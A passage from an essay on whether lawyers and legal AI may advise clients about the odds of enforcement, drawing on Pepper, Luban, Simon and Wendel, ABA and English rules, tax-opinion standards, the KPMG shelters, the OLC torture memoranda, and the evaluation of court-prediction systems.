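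Pepper also gives a real example from employment law of how odds can mislead. Zoë Baird's lawyer had told her that civil penalties were "technically applicable" to hiring household workers who were in the country illegally, but that no employer in Connecticut had ever been sanctioned for it. She later lost the nomination for US Attorney General because of the hiring. The lawyer's advice covered how officials had treated private employers, but not what would happen if the hiring became public.

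### Objections from Luban, Simon and Wendel

Luban objects that advice about odds often answers a different question from the one the client asked. He imagines a client who wants to know how to comply with workplace safety law. A lawyer guided by Holmes's bad man would instead give advice about evading the law, telling the client that inspectors reach fewer than 4% of workplaces in a year and need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in.

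Luban would not have the lawyer withhold such figures from a client who asks for them, but he sees no good reason to volunteer them. He and Pepper would therefore both let the lawyer answer the manager's direct question. They disagree mainly about the client who asks only what the law requires.

Luban has practical reasons for silence in that case. Lawyers who assume that every client is a bad man tend to produce bad men, as in divorces where decent people hire an aggressive lawyer for protection and end up in years of conflict. And if every lawyer advised clients on that assumption, legislators and officials would have to toughen the rules, so the advantage would not last. Luban also considers the complaint that a conscientious client, "Mr. Good", pays to comply while a less scrupulous one learns that he needn't. He replies that a lawyer who tells Mr. Good how to comply has fully explained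 his legal duty and has not treated him unfairly.

Pepper's best reply is that this rewards clients who know what to ask. The reply is strong when a rule is effectively never enforced. A couple might save tax by divorcing but still living together, in a state with an old fornication statute that nobody enforces. A lawyer who told them about the statute but not that it is unenforced would be giving poor advice. The reply is weaker when a law is still enforced but enforcement is underfunded. A café owner who learns the wage rules but not the inspection rate loses a chance to profit by breaking those rules, and it is hard to see why a lawyer owes anyone that chance.

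Luban took a stricter view in an earlier exchange, which Pepper quotes. He wrote that advising an industrial client that pollution standards are rarely enforced, and so need not be obeyed, is "no different at all" from giving the same advice about the law against murder. Pepper's position is more persuasive here, because regulations forbid many things that may be harmless, and a lawyer can reasonably treat releasing a trace of ammonia differently from killing someone.

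In *Ethical Discretion in Lawyering*, the legal scholar William Simon (1988) argues that lawyers should judge the merits themselves and seek to "do justice". By this he means weighing the client's claims against those of opposing parties and asking how reliable the ordinary legal procedures are for the problem at hand. Luban quotes him in *Reason and Passion in Legal Ethics* as using "justice" interchangeably with "legal merit", so the lawyer is making a legal judgment from legal sources.

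Luban describes one of Simon's examples. A woman's welfare payments are lower because she lives with a relative rent-free, and she could restore them by paying the relative a nominal rent. Simon would have her lawyer study the regulation's wording, the cases and the legislative history to see whether the regulation was clearly meant to prevent such arrangements. The less clear that purpose is, the more appropriate it is for the lawyer to suggest the nominal rent.

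In the contractor case, the law's purpose is fairly clear, since employment law exists to protect people like these workers. The reliability of the procedures also matters. If inspectors look at only one firm in twenty, a lawyer cannot assume that a court will later correct a bad classification. On Simon's approach, the low odds of inspection that make going ahead attractive to the firm are a reason for its lawyer to take more care.

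The obvious objection is that Simon makes the lawyer an unappointed judge who has heard only one side. Clients with the same facts could get different help depending on which lawyer they chose. Simon can answer that lawyers already make such judgments when they decide how hard to push a doubtful claim, and that legal merit at least gives others a standard for criticising those judgments. Luban objects instead that Simon leaves too little room for personal morality. In *The Legal and the Ethical in Legal Ethics*, Simon replies that legal and moral terms are not mutually exclusive and that the dispute is about emphasis.

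Bradley Wendel, a law professor at Cornell, notes in *The Rule of Law and Legal-Process Reasons in Attorney Advising* (2019) that Hart required only judges to take the internal point of view, which left open what attitude citizens and their advisers should take. Wendel argues that lawyers must take the internal point of view too. Most legal questions in business never reach a court, so the law guides conduct only if lawyers apply it in good faith.

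Wendel's main argument concerns the people whom the client's conduct affects. Someone who treats legal penalties as the price of an act can tell them only, "If I do this to you, bad things won't happen to me." A worker who has lost overtime pay wants a justification that a fellow citizen could accept, and a 5% inspection rate doesn't provide one. Wendel doesn't claim that every legal question has one right answer. A lawyer may advise that the workers are contractors if that is a reasonable reading of the law, even if another lawyer would disagree, but the inspection rate doesn't affect whether the reading is reasonable.

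Simon, reviewing Wendel's earlier book *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law*, calls this kind of theory authoritarian. He thinks its proponents see lawyers' contextual judgment as a threat to social order, much as libertarians see it as a threat to the client's autonomy, and he finds neither view a plausible starting point. His criticism has some force for laws that are unjust or obsolete.

A lawyer can fully accept that wage law binds the firm and still report how often inspectors visit, just as a labour department official could. Wendel's argument shows that the lawyer must not present the 5% figure as if it made the plan lawful, but not that the lawyer must conceal it. Wendel is therefore closer to Pepper on the manager's question than their theories suggest. Pepper also warns lawyers against assuming that a client is Holmes's bad man, and he wants the lawyer to talk to the manager about what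 the firm is trying to do and who would bear the cost.

### What the American rules permit

The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in the form that each state adopts. Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". The advice may cover moral, economic, social and political factors as well as law, so a lawyer may mention what the workers would lose. Under the official comments, the client is entitled to an honest assessment, even an unwelcome one. Under the same comments, lawyers generally need not give advice until a client asks, but they may have to when the client's plan is likely to have serious legal consequences for the client.

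Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to encourage or help a client to do something the lawyer knows is a crime or a fraud, but it lets the lawyer "discuss the legal consequences of any proposed course of conduct". The comments allow an honest opinion about the actual consequences likely to follow. They distinguish analyzing the legal aspects of questionable conduct from recommending the means by which someone might commit a crime or fraud "with impunity". Once the client's wrongdoing has begun, the lawyer must not suggest how to conceal it.

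Pepper reads the permission broadly. He reasons that if getting caught is a legal consequence, a lawyer may discuss how likely it is. He also says the contrast in the comments is less sharp than it looks, because for some clients the information is itself the means. In 1995 he could find no published case in which a court or disciplinary body had punished a lawyer solely for giving a client accurate legal information. The lawyers in the cases he did find had done more than that. In a Colorado case, an employee who was about to relocate could claim the costs of selling a house, but he didn't own one. His lawyer advised a sham sale of his sister's house. When she refused, the lawyer went ahead with a false settlement statement and took more than three-fifths of the money as a fee. The court disbarred the lawyer.

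Rule 1.2(d) is surprisingly narrow. Many breaches of employment law are neither crimes nor frauds, so the rule does not prohibit a lawyer from recommending them. Pepper describes labour lawyers who openly advised employers to commit unfair labour practices to defeat a union. The employer would owe only back pay and reinstatement, often years later, after the union campaign had usually failed. Nobody disciplined these lawyers. A lawyer who recommended the contractor plan because of its $38,000 expected gain would be doing something similar.

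States can close this gap. New York's version of the rule prohibits helping with conduct the lawyer knows is "illegal or fraudulent", and "illegal" can cover a civil breach. Open Casebook's *Practical Application of Rules and Research* reproduces a state version of Rule 1.2 that lets a lawyer refuse to take part in conduct the lawyer believes is unlawful, even if there is some argument that it is legal. That provision would protect a lawyer who declined to draft the contractor agreements.

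In 2023 the ABA tightened a related rule, Rule 1.16, which now requires lawyers to assess the facts of each representation, at the start and as it continues, and to refuse or withdraw if a client insists on using their services to commit a crime or fraud. A lawyer who suspects what the manager plans to do therefore has a reason to ask.

### Candour to a client and candour to a court

Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer also owes a duty of candour to the court. The lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to the court, or offer evidence that the lawyer knows is false. The lawyer must also disclose any legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows is directly adverse to the client, if the other side has not mentioned it. These duties apply even where they require the lawyer to reveal confidential information.

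Suppose an inspector does investigate the firm and the case goes to court. The lawyer has already told the manager that the workers are employees on the best reading of the statute and that the firm will probably lose. In court, the lawyer may still argue that the workers are contractors, provided the argument isn't frivolous, and need not tell the judge either opinion. But if the appeal court above that judge has held that workers in the same position are employees, and the workers' lawyer has missed the decision, the firm's lawyer must cite it, and can then argue that it doesn't apply.

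The judge is entitled to the adverse precedent but not to the lawyer's opinion of the case, while the client is entitled to both and can normally expect the lawyer to keep them confidential outside the courtroom. A brief that cites every adverse precedent and explains each one away is proper advocacy and meets the lawyer's duty to the court, but sending it to the client as advice would mislead the client about how weak the case is. Legal AI makes this mistake easy, because the same tool will write a brief or an advice letter from nearly the same request.

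Candour to courts also does little for workers whose case never reaches one. In the invented example, there is a 95% chance that no inspector investigates. If none does and the workers don't sue, Rule 3.3 never applies, and the only professional duties that do are those governing the lawyer's conversation with the firm.

### How the rules reach legal AI

None of these rules mentions chatbots, and a chatbot has no licence that a disciplinary body could revoke. The rules apply to legal AI through the lawyer who uses it. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the conduct of people who assist them is compatible with the lawyers' own obligations. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title, which covers nonlawyers, and added comments about outside services, including internet-based ones. The text of the rule still refers to a "person",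 a word that describes a paralegal better than a program.

The ABA's ethics committee applied the rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. How much of a tool's work lawyers must check depends on the tool and the task, and they don't always have to repeat all of it. A tool that summarises a contract needs less checking than one that produces legal conclusions. But the committee said that lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or to do other work that needs a lawyer's judgment. Firms must have clear policies on AI use and train people to follow them. A lawyer who files a brief citing cases that a tool invented may breach the duty of candour to the court.

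The committee said that lawyers need to consult the client when a tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case, and gave the example of using AI to evaluate the likely outcome of litigation. If a classifier produced the 60% and the firm plans to rely on it, the lawyer should tell the manager where the number came from. The opinion doesn't discuss the odds of enforcement.

ABA opinions are advisory, and state committees issue their own. The Texas ethics committee's Opinion 705 (February 2025) also requires lawyers to verify what a generative tool produces. Under all these opinions, AI advice becomes the lawyer's advice once the lawyer passes it on. If a system drafts a letter telling the firm to go ahead because inspectors rarely come, and the lawyer signs it, the committee will examine the lawyer's conduct.

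When a manager puts the same question to a general chatbot, the company that runs it owes the manager no duty under Rule 2.1 to be candid, and Rule 1.2(d) does not prohibit the company from recommending a fraud. Ordinary criminal and civil law still applies to the company. State laws against practising law without a licence may also apply, and recent lawsuits have begun to test whether they do.

Some statutes treat lawyers more leniently than other advisers. In California, a paid adviser who knowingly advises an employer to treat a worker as a contractor to avoid employee status is jointly liable with the employer if the worker turns out to be an employee. The statute exempts lawyers who give legal advice in the course of practice. It does not exempt software companies, though it is far from clear that a company "knowingly" gives the advice its chatbot generates.

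### England and Wales

In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) requires solicitors to act in each client's best interests and to uphold the rule of law and the proper administration of justice. If these duties conflict, the wider public interest prevails. The SRA's code has no counterpart to the sentence in Rule 1.2(d) that allows American lawyers to discuss the consequences of any plan. It does require solicitors to put clients in a position to make informed decisions, which would normally support answering a direct question about inspections. But a solicitor who recommended breaking employment law because the odds were good would struggle to reconcile that advice with the duty to uphold the rule of law, whether or not the breach was a crime. On this point the English rules are closer to Wendel's view, while the ABA's wording is closer to Pepper's.

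The duty of candour to the court is also broader in England. Solicitors must tell the court about cases and statutory provisions they know of that are likely to materially affect the outcome. American lawyers need only disclose authority from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to their client's position and that the other side has left out.

In England, as in the US, lawyers are responsible for their use of AI. In June 2025, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a case about lawyers who had cited non-existent cases to judges, the High Court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. It matters that the duty covers advice to clients, because an opponent or judge who would notice a false statement may never see the advice letter that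 contains it.

The SRA authorises firms as well as individual solicitors, so it can also regulate legal AI through the firms that provide it. In 2025 it approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The firm's system may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable for what it does. American regulation applies mainly to individual lawyers, so it covers less of a service in which a product does most of the work. A general chatbot is outside both systems unless a lawyer or an authorised firm takes responsibility for it.

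### What the lawyer may tell the contractor firm

The ABA's wording allows the lawyer to answer the manager's question. A candid lawyer would begin with the best reading of the law, that the workers are employees and the firm should treat them as such. The lawyer could then give the court forecast and the size of the penalty, and say that published figures suggest an inspection is unlikely. The advice would be inaccurate if the lawyer let the manager treat 5% as the whole risk, because that figure covers only inspections and the workers can bring claims themselves.

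The lawyer may also help the firm change its practices to stay within the law. If the firm is willing to let the workers set their own hours, take other clients and send substitutes, they may really become contractors, and the lawyer can properly draft agreements that reflect this. Drafting the same agreements would be improper if the lawyer knew that supervisors would keep setting shifts and that the firm would show the agreements to an inspector. The lawyer would then be helping to deceive an official, which is likely to be fraud.

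Other help with avoiding detection is just as clearly prohibited once the underlying conduct is criminal or fraudulent. The lawyer may not advise the firm to keep its shift rosters off the computer, or to backdate contracts after an inspector has written to it. Nor may the lawyer pass on a leaked schedule of inspections, which would be like telling the burglar when the police patrol. These acts would help the firm thwart inspectors, whereas the published 5% only describes what inspectors do.

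A bare recommendation to go ahead is harder to classify. If the breach is only civil, the ABA's Rule 1.2(d) does not prohibit the recommendation, but New York's wording probably does. The lawyer may not be able to tell whether the breach is civil or criminal. Pepper observes that in much regulatory law the agency can choose between civil and criminal penalties after the client has acted.

The lawyer's advice can also change the client's liability. Under US federal law, wilfully violating the minimum wage and overtime rules is a crime and gives workers three years to sue instead of two. An employer who honestly misjudges a difficult test has not acted wilfully, but one who underpays workers after reading a letter explaining that they are employees is much more likely to have done so. Pepper noticed the same effect in negligence cases, where a lawyer's explanation of the law can supply the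 state of mind that justifies punitive damages. The manager assumed a fixed penalty of $400,000, but that assumption may no longer hold after candid advice about the firm's duty.

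## Tax opinions and government memoranda as test cases

The adviser would have had less freedom if the manager had asked about payroll taxes instead of wage law. Whether a US firm must withhold tax from its workers' pay also depends on whether they are employees, but lawyers and accountants who give written advice on that question must follow a Treasury rule. The rule allows them to predict how a court would decide but bars them from considering how likely enforcement is. Government lawyers have a different difficulty, because no court will ever rule on some of the questions they answer. Both fields have had a scandal, and the investigations that followed showed in unusual detail how the advisers reached their answers.

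### Confidence levels in tax opinions

A tax opinion is a letter telling a client whether a tax treatment is lawful and how likely it is to survive if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) challenges it. Advisers express this likelihood in stock phrases, not all of which have clear definitions, according to The Tax Adviser, a magazine for practitioners. The percentages below come mostly from the law firm Wood LLP's *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable*. The figure for "realistic possibility" and the lower figure for "reasonable basis" come from the Federal Bar Association's *Reliance on Authorities Penalties and Penalty Defenses* (2022).

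| Phrase | Chance of winning if challenged |
|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 10% to 20% |
| Reasonable basis | At least 20%, or about one in three |
| Realistic possibility of success | About one in three |
| Substantial authority | About 40% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| Should | About 60% |
| Will | Nearly certain |

Wood LLP concedes in *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* that tax opinion standards are imprecise and that some clients may not know that phrases like "substantial authority" indicate a standard at all. A client who reads that there is "substantial authority" for a plan could easily feel reassured, when the adviser means that the client would probably lose.

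The regulations define the order of the levels more firmly than the numbers. An earlier Treasury regulation, *Substantial authority* in the Code of Federal Regulations, ranked substantial authority above a reasonable basis and below "more likely than not", which it defined as a better than 50% chance in litigation. Substantial authority can protect a taxpayer from the penalty for understating tax. Under the current regulation, as published in the eCFR, the IRS calculates that penalty as if the taxpayer had correctly reported any item with substantial authority behind it. For a tax shelter, the taxpayer must also have reasonably believed that the treatment was more likely than not correct. Outside tax shelters, a taxpayer whose position had a 40% chance of success can therefore lose in court, pay the tax and still avoid this penalty.

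These percentages are forecasts of how a court would rule if it did its job properly. "Realistic possibility" depends on what a well-informed analysis of the law and facts would conclude about a position's chance of success "on its merits". That seems to exclude hunches that the government's lawyers will miss the point or that a certain judge dislikes the IRS. These forecasts therefore stay closer to the best reading of the law than those from a classifier trained on judges' actual decisions.

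### The ban on counting audit odds

Treasury Circular 230 sets the rules for people who practise before the IRS. Under section 10.37, which FindLaw reproduces, a practitioner evaluating a tax matter in written advice must not "take into account the possibility that a tax return will not be audited" or the chance that an auditor will overlook the issue.

Applying the levels to the invented firm shows why the ban is needed. If there is a 60% chance that a court would class the workers as employees, treating them as contractors has a 40% chance of surviving a challenge, which is roughly substantial authority. Now suppose the adviser also counts the 5% chance of an inspection. The firm's chance of avoiding a defeat becomes

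1 − 0.05 × 0.60 = 97%

and the adviser could move the same plan up to "will". Even a plan that was certain to fail in court would score 95%. As Wood LLP's *How Tax Opinions Help* observes, audits are rare in reality, so without the ban almost any plan could earn the top grade, and the grades would no longer measure the strength of the legal position.

The ban is close to the narrower rule that Pepper considered for lawyers in general. But Section 10.37 covers written advice and the evaluation of the tax matter, so an adviser can apparently still tell a client in conversation that audits are rare. An earlier version, *Requirements for other written advice* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also barred practitioners from counting on a settlement. The present text, which Schreiber (2014) reported would apply from June 12, 2014, dropped that restriction. Settlement is an intermediate case because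 what the IRS will accept depends partly on how it expects a court to rule.

### KPMG's tax shelters

The accounting firm KPMG sold clients opinion letters that addressed the permitted question of whether a court would uphold the tax treatment, but the letters were false. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff report *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), which draws on the firm's internal emails.

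KPMG sold one tax shelter, called BLIPS, to 186 people in about a year, starting in October 1999. A bank nominally lent tens of millions of dollars to a shell corporation and added tens of millions more as a "loan premium". The borrower had to keep 101% of the loan proceeds on deposit with the bank, so only a small part of the money went into real investments. The arrangement produced a large loss on paper, which the client used to offset other income. The fee was 7% of the loss, or $1.4 million for a $20 million loss.

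KPMG's policy was to sell only products that were "more likely than not" to survive a challenge, a higher standard than the one-in-three chance its professional body accepted. BLIPS could meet that standard only if clients had a reasonable prospect of making a profit apart from the tax saving. In spring 1999 a technical reviewer there learned from the investment firm involved that the chance of a profit was "remote", and told colleagues that he was not comfortable with the product. The head of the tax practice complained that the delay was the opposite of "speed to market".

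KPMG dealt with the problem by adding to the facts its opinion assumed. The standard letter included a statement that the client had independently reviewed the economics of the investment and believed there was a reasonable opportunity to earn a profit. KPMG had written this statement itself and sometimes refused to let clients change it. The reviewer then agreed he could "reluctantly live with" a more-likely-than-not opinion, although another reviewer still dissented on whether the client had really borrowed the money. Two months after the firm approved BLIPS, the first reviewer calculated that the planned currency trades would need to return 240% a year to break even.

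A court that believed the client's statement might have upheld the tax treatment, so the forecast depended on facts that KPMG had invented. Leaving out the odds of an audit does not prevent this. The current section 10.37 separately forbids practitioners to rely on statements they know or should know are incorrect. A legal AI system that accepts the user's account of the facts has the same weakness, and it may be unable to tell when that account is false.

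KPMG did consider the odds of enforcement when deciding about its own conduct, which is the same reasoning as in the contractor case. Promoters had to register tax shelters with the IRS. In a 1998 memorandum, a KPMG tax professional recommended against registering OPIS, the predecessor of BLIPS, even assuming that the law required it. An average sale would bring in $360,000 in fees and expose the firm to a penalty of at most $31,000. The tax professional added that the IRS had shown little enthusiasm for enforcing the requirement and that no competitor was known to register such products. The head of professional practice for tax advised registration, but the head of the tax practice overruled him.

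KPMG sold OPIS in 79 transactions, so its maximum penalty, based on the memorandum's figures, would have been about $2.4 million. In August 2005 the firm admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). Of this, $100 million was a civil fine for failing to register its shelters, $128 million represented the fees it had earned on four of them, and $228 million was restitution for taxes the government could no longer collect because KPMG had held back documents. The government deferred prosecution in return for the payment and KPMG's agreement to stop selling pre-packaged tax products, close its tax practice for wealthy individuals and accept an independent monitor for three years. The four shelters had generated at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in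 tax.

The prosecution of individuals went less smoothly. According to Wood LLP, the judge dismissed the indictments of 13 defendants because of misconduct by the prosecutors. A jury convicted three of the remaining four, and one, a former senior tax manager, received a ten-year sentence and a $6 million fine. The IRS later imposed a $160 million penalty on him for failing to register several shelters.

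The case doesn't establish that ignoring the law because of weak enforcement is a bad bet for someone who cares only about money. Senate staff reviewed more than 235 boxes of documents in their investigation of the tax-shelter industry, but those would not include documents from a firm that made the same calculation and was never caught. The memorandum may even have been right about how little the IRS was doing in 1998. But it wrongly treated the statutory penalty as the most the firm could lose, much as the manager assumed that the penalty for misclassifying workers was fixed at $400,000.

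### The Office of Legal Counsel's choice

The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, gives the President and executive agencies legal advice that they treat as binding. When the President wants to do something of doubtful legality, the office could forecast how the courts would rule, give its own best reading of the law, or write the most plausible defence it can find.

Suppose an agency asks whether it may run a secret surveillance programme. The courts would probably dismiss any lawsuit because nobody could prove that the agency had watched them, so the forecast would be that the government wins. The best reading of the law might still be that a statute forbids the programme, while a clever advocate might find a non-frivolous argument for an exception. An official who received only one of these answers, without being told which, could easily misunderstand it.

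The Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) instructs the office's lawyers to give their "best understanding of what the law requires", rather than defend what an agency wants to do as an advocate would. It explains that the office often handles new questions that courts are unlikely to resolve, so its advice "may effectively be the final word". The office also generally avoids questions that are about to come up in the government's own litigation, so a larger share of the questions it does answer are ones that courts won't hear.

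Several of the office's procedures are meant to keep its advice honest. A second deputy reviews each draft opinion, and when agencies disagree, each submits its arguments. If a plan is unlawful, the lawyers try to suggest a lawful alternative, just as the contractor firm's lawyer could do.

However, the office doesn't read the law exactly as a court would. It ordinarily gives great weight to its own past opinions, and its analysis may reflect the traditions of the executive branch. An early mistake could therefore shape later opinions for years without a court correcting it, though the office can reconsider and withdraw an opinion.

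### The interrogation memoranda

The Office of Legal Counsel first wrote down its practices in *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005), after its worst known failure. On August 1, 2002, Jay Bybee, who led the office, signed a memorandum on the federal statute that makes torture a crime. His deputy, John Yoo, had drafted much of it. They concluded that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure or even death. They took this test from unrelated statutes on emergency medical benefits. They also argued that the statute could not restrict interrogations that the President ordered in wartime. A second memorandum of the same date approved specific techniques for the CIA, including waterboarding.

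The first memorandum leaked in 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, by then head of the office, withdrew it. Yin notes that Daniel Levin wrote the replacement after Goldsmith had left. Levin rejected the organ-failure test, but added in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under his reading. This left interrogators in much the same legal position as before. The office did not withdraw the memorandum on specific techniques until April 2009. By then, nineteen former lawyers from the office had published ten principles for it in response to what Johnsen (2007) calls the "Torture Opinion".

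The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility (not the IRS office of the same name) investigated Yoo and Bybee over their memoranda. JURIST's *DOJ clears Bush administration lawyers of professional misconduct allegations* (2010) reports that the office found Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by violating his duty to give "thorough, objective and candid" advice, and Bybee had recklessly disregarded his duty of independent judgment. The American Bar Association's rules impose similar duties on lawyers advising private clients. If the department had accepted the findings, the two men could have faced disbarment, as Mother Jones' *OPR* (2010) explains.

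Bybee's lawyers, Mahoney and Johnson, argued in *Classified Response to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of Professional Responsibility* that he had answered unsettled questions in good faith during a national crisis, and that many senior officials had reviewed the memoranda and agreed with them. They said it would have been irresponsible to delay the opinions for more polishing. David Margolis, a senior career official at the department, made the final decision. In *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, Margolis (2010) replaced the findings of misconduct with one of "poor judgment". He thought that the investigators had not identified a clear standard that the authors knew they were breaking, and that Yoo sincerely held extreme views about presidential power.

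The 2002 memorandum looks like an advocate's defence, but if Margolis was right about Yoo, it may have been what its main author really thought the law was. This is a problem for anyone who wants advisers to give a best reading, because requiring sincerity would not have improved the memorandum. A better test is whether the adviser dealt with the strongest contrary authority. The memorandum did not mention *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Any reader could discover that omission without knowing what Yoo believed. A lawyer honestly trying to forecast the Supreme Court could not have left *Youngstown* out, so a careful court forecast would probably have been better than the advice the President got.

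### Advice that no court will test

Forecasts are a poor substitute for a best reading when a court is unlikely to hear the matter, partly because nobody finds out whether they were right. The IRS eventually challenged BLIPS and published a notice about it, so later advisers could learn from the result. An opinion on a secret programme may never be tested this way, and there may be few similar rulings to base a forecast on.

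The advice can also change the odds it describes. The Justice Department would have to bring any federal prosecution under the torture statute, and it can hardly prosecute people for doing what it told them was lawful. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said the department would not prosecute interrogators who had followed its advice in good faith. If the office had based its opinion on the chance of prosecution, it would largely have been predicting the effect of its own opinion. This is close to the circularity Hart saw in a judge trying to predict his own ruling.

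The people affected also have no other protection. No lawyer represents a detainee when the office drafts an opinion, and no judge will hear the detainee's side later. The counterarguments will therefore be missing if the office's lawyers leave them to someone else.

A defender of the advocate's approach could reply that voters elected the President, not the office's lawyers, so the President should get the benefit of a reasonable doubt. This argument is more convincing for published opinions, which Congress and voters can at least dispute, than for secret ones. The 2010 memorandum presumes that significant opinions should be published but exempts classified information, and the interrogation memoranda were the kind of advice that exemption covers.

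The contractor case falls between tax and secret interrogation, because an inspection is unlikely but the workers know how the firm treats them and can sue. The less likely a challenge is, the more the client's conduct depends on whether the adviser has read the law correctly.

Investigators looked at these documents because something had gone badly wrong, so the two scandals show how advice can fail but are almost no evidence of how often it does. KPMG had more than 500 active tax products, and the Senate staff studied only four of them closely. Most of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions cause no scandal. The scandals also don't isolate the cause of the bad advice. KPMG's reviewers were under pressure to approve a profitable product, and the office's lawyers were working for a President who wanted an answer soon after the September 11 attacks. Either group might have given bad advice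 whatever question it had set out to answer.

A language model can't earn a bonus or lose a licence, so these human motives don't carry over directly. But people can still get a second favourable opinion that is hardly independent of the first. KPMG's clients could get one from a law firm that had compared drafts with KPMG, and a chatbot user can get one by rewording the question for the same model.

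In June 2026 the IRS issued guidance confirming that Circular 230 duties still apply when practitioners use AI, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. An accountant who sends a client an AI-drafted opinion must therefore make sure that its "more likely than not" estimate doesn't include the chance of escaping an audit. A taxpayer who asks a general chatbot directly has no such assurance, because section 10.37 of the circular binds only practitioners.

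## How well prediction systems forecast courts

Researchers test prediction systems by comparing their forecasts with what the courts decided. Few tax advisers check their own "more likely than not" opinions this way, although they put percentages on them. Published scores for prediction systems range from no better than guessing to 97%, and much of the spread comes from how the researchers set up the test.

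### How a prediction study works

A classifier for worker status, for example, predicts whether the result of a case is "employee" or "contractor". That result is the case's label. The inputs are whatever the researchers give the classifier about each case, such as a description of how the firm organised the work. The researchers train the classifier on some of the cases and keep the rest as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test cases the classifier gets right.

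An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common outcome. In the federal opinions that Alexander and Feizollahi examined, judges found contractor status 38% of the time. A program that always answered "not a contractor" would be right 62% of the time, so a classifier with 65% accuracy would be only slightly better.

Calibration is how closely a system's percentages match actual results. If a system gives a hundred firms a 60% chance of losing, about sixty should lose. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between each forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages the squares over all the cases, so lower is better. A 60% forecast of a loss adds 0.16 if the firm loses and 0.36 if it wins. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Calibration matters more than accuracy to a client who will multiply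 the 60% by $400,000, because forecasts of 55% and 95% both count as predicting "employee" when accuracy is measured.

### Early results

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) describes a contest that Theodore Ruger and colleagues ran over the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. Their program used six facts about each case, including the issue, the types of party and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. They compared its forecasts with those of 83 law professors and appellate lawyers, who each forecast only cases in their own field. The program got 75% of the cases right and the experts 59%, or 66% when the experts on each case voted.

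Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) forecast US Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015, predicting each term from earlier terms only. Their method, a random forest, combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. It correctly predicted about 70% of case outcomes and 72% of individual votes. Over the most recent century, they found it was only about 5% better than a simple baseline.

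The landmark European study is *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016). It used 584 judgments on three rights (freedom from torture, fair trial, and private and family life), selected so that the Court had found a violation in exactly half. Its program used the words and topics in each judgment, with the operative part removed, to predict whether the Court had found a violation. Its accuracy averaged 79%, against a baseline of 50%.

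The section on the facts was the best predictor, which Aletras and colleagues considered more consistent with legal realism than with judges following rules. That inference is weak because a court that strictly followed rules would also decide differently when the facts differed.

### What inflates the scores

A worse problem with the facts section is that the Court wrote it. A judge who has concluded that some workers are employees may describe at length how supervisors set their shifts and mention only in passing that the workers owned their vans. A program that reads this account partly detects the judge's conclusion. Aletras and colleagues, who used judgments because they couldn't get the original applications, acknowledged the risk but argued that the European Court mostly adopts facts that national courts have already found and that the parties seldom dispute them. This argument is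 reasonable for that court but less so for a trial judge who has to choose between two witnesses.

Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 (7%) did so (discussed in Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024, *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*). Most of the others used the text of the judgment, typically the court's statement of the facts, which was written after the decision and isn't available to a client seeking advice. Accuracy was much lower in the few papers that made real forecasts.

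Sometimes the text still contains the answer. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) tested nine language models on decisions from five national registries. On a Dutch task that asked for the type of document, a keyword search without AI scored 96%, because the type is printed near the top. When Ovcharov masked those words, one model fell from 100% to 52%. On the task that asked for the result of the case, which used French cases with the ruling removed, seven of the models scored between 30% and 41%, while always choosing the most common result scored 32%. The models had to reply with a single label, so they might do better if allowed to reason at length.

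Dates can also leak information about the outcome. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's inputs included the date of the Court's decision, which nobody knows in advance. That date may help predict the outcome because a divided court takes longer to decide. Stiglitz retrained their method for the term that began in October 2024. It predicted 75% of cases correctly with all its inputs and 73% with only those available at oral argument. Always predicting "reverse" was also correct in 73% of cases.

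Splitting cases at random between training and testing overstates how well a program forecasts. Cases from the same term share a political climate and the same relations among the judges, so training on half of a term gives a program an advantage in predicting the other half. It lacks that advantage with the future cases that clients ask about. Later models of the European Court averaged 75% accuracy across nine rights, but only 58% to 68% when they had to forecast later cases from earlier ones.

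Tests on past cases can overstate how well a language model forecasts courts, because rulings are public and its training data may include the outcomes. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this problem with programming puzzles. The original GPT-4 solved most of the puzzles published before its training data ended and failed on later ones. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the true cutoff can be months later. It is safer to test a model only on rulings issued after its release.

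### Forecasts of rulings that came later

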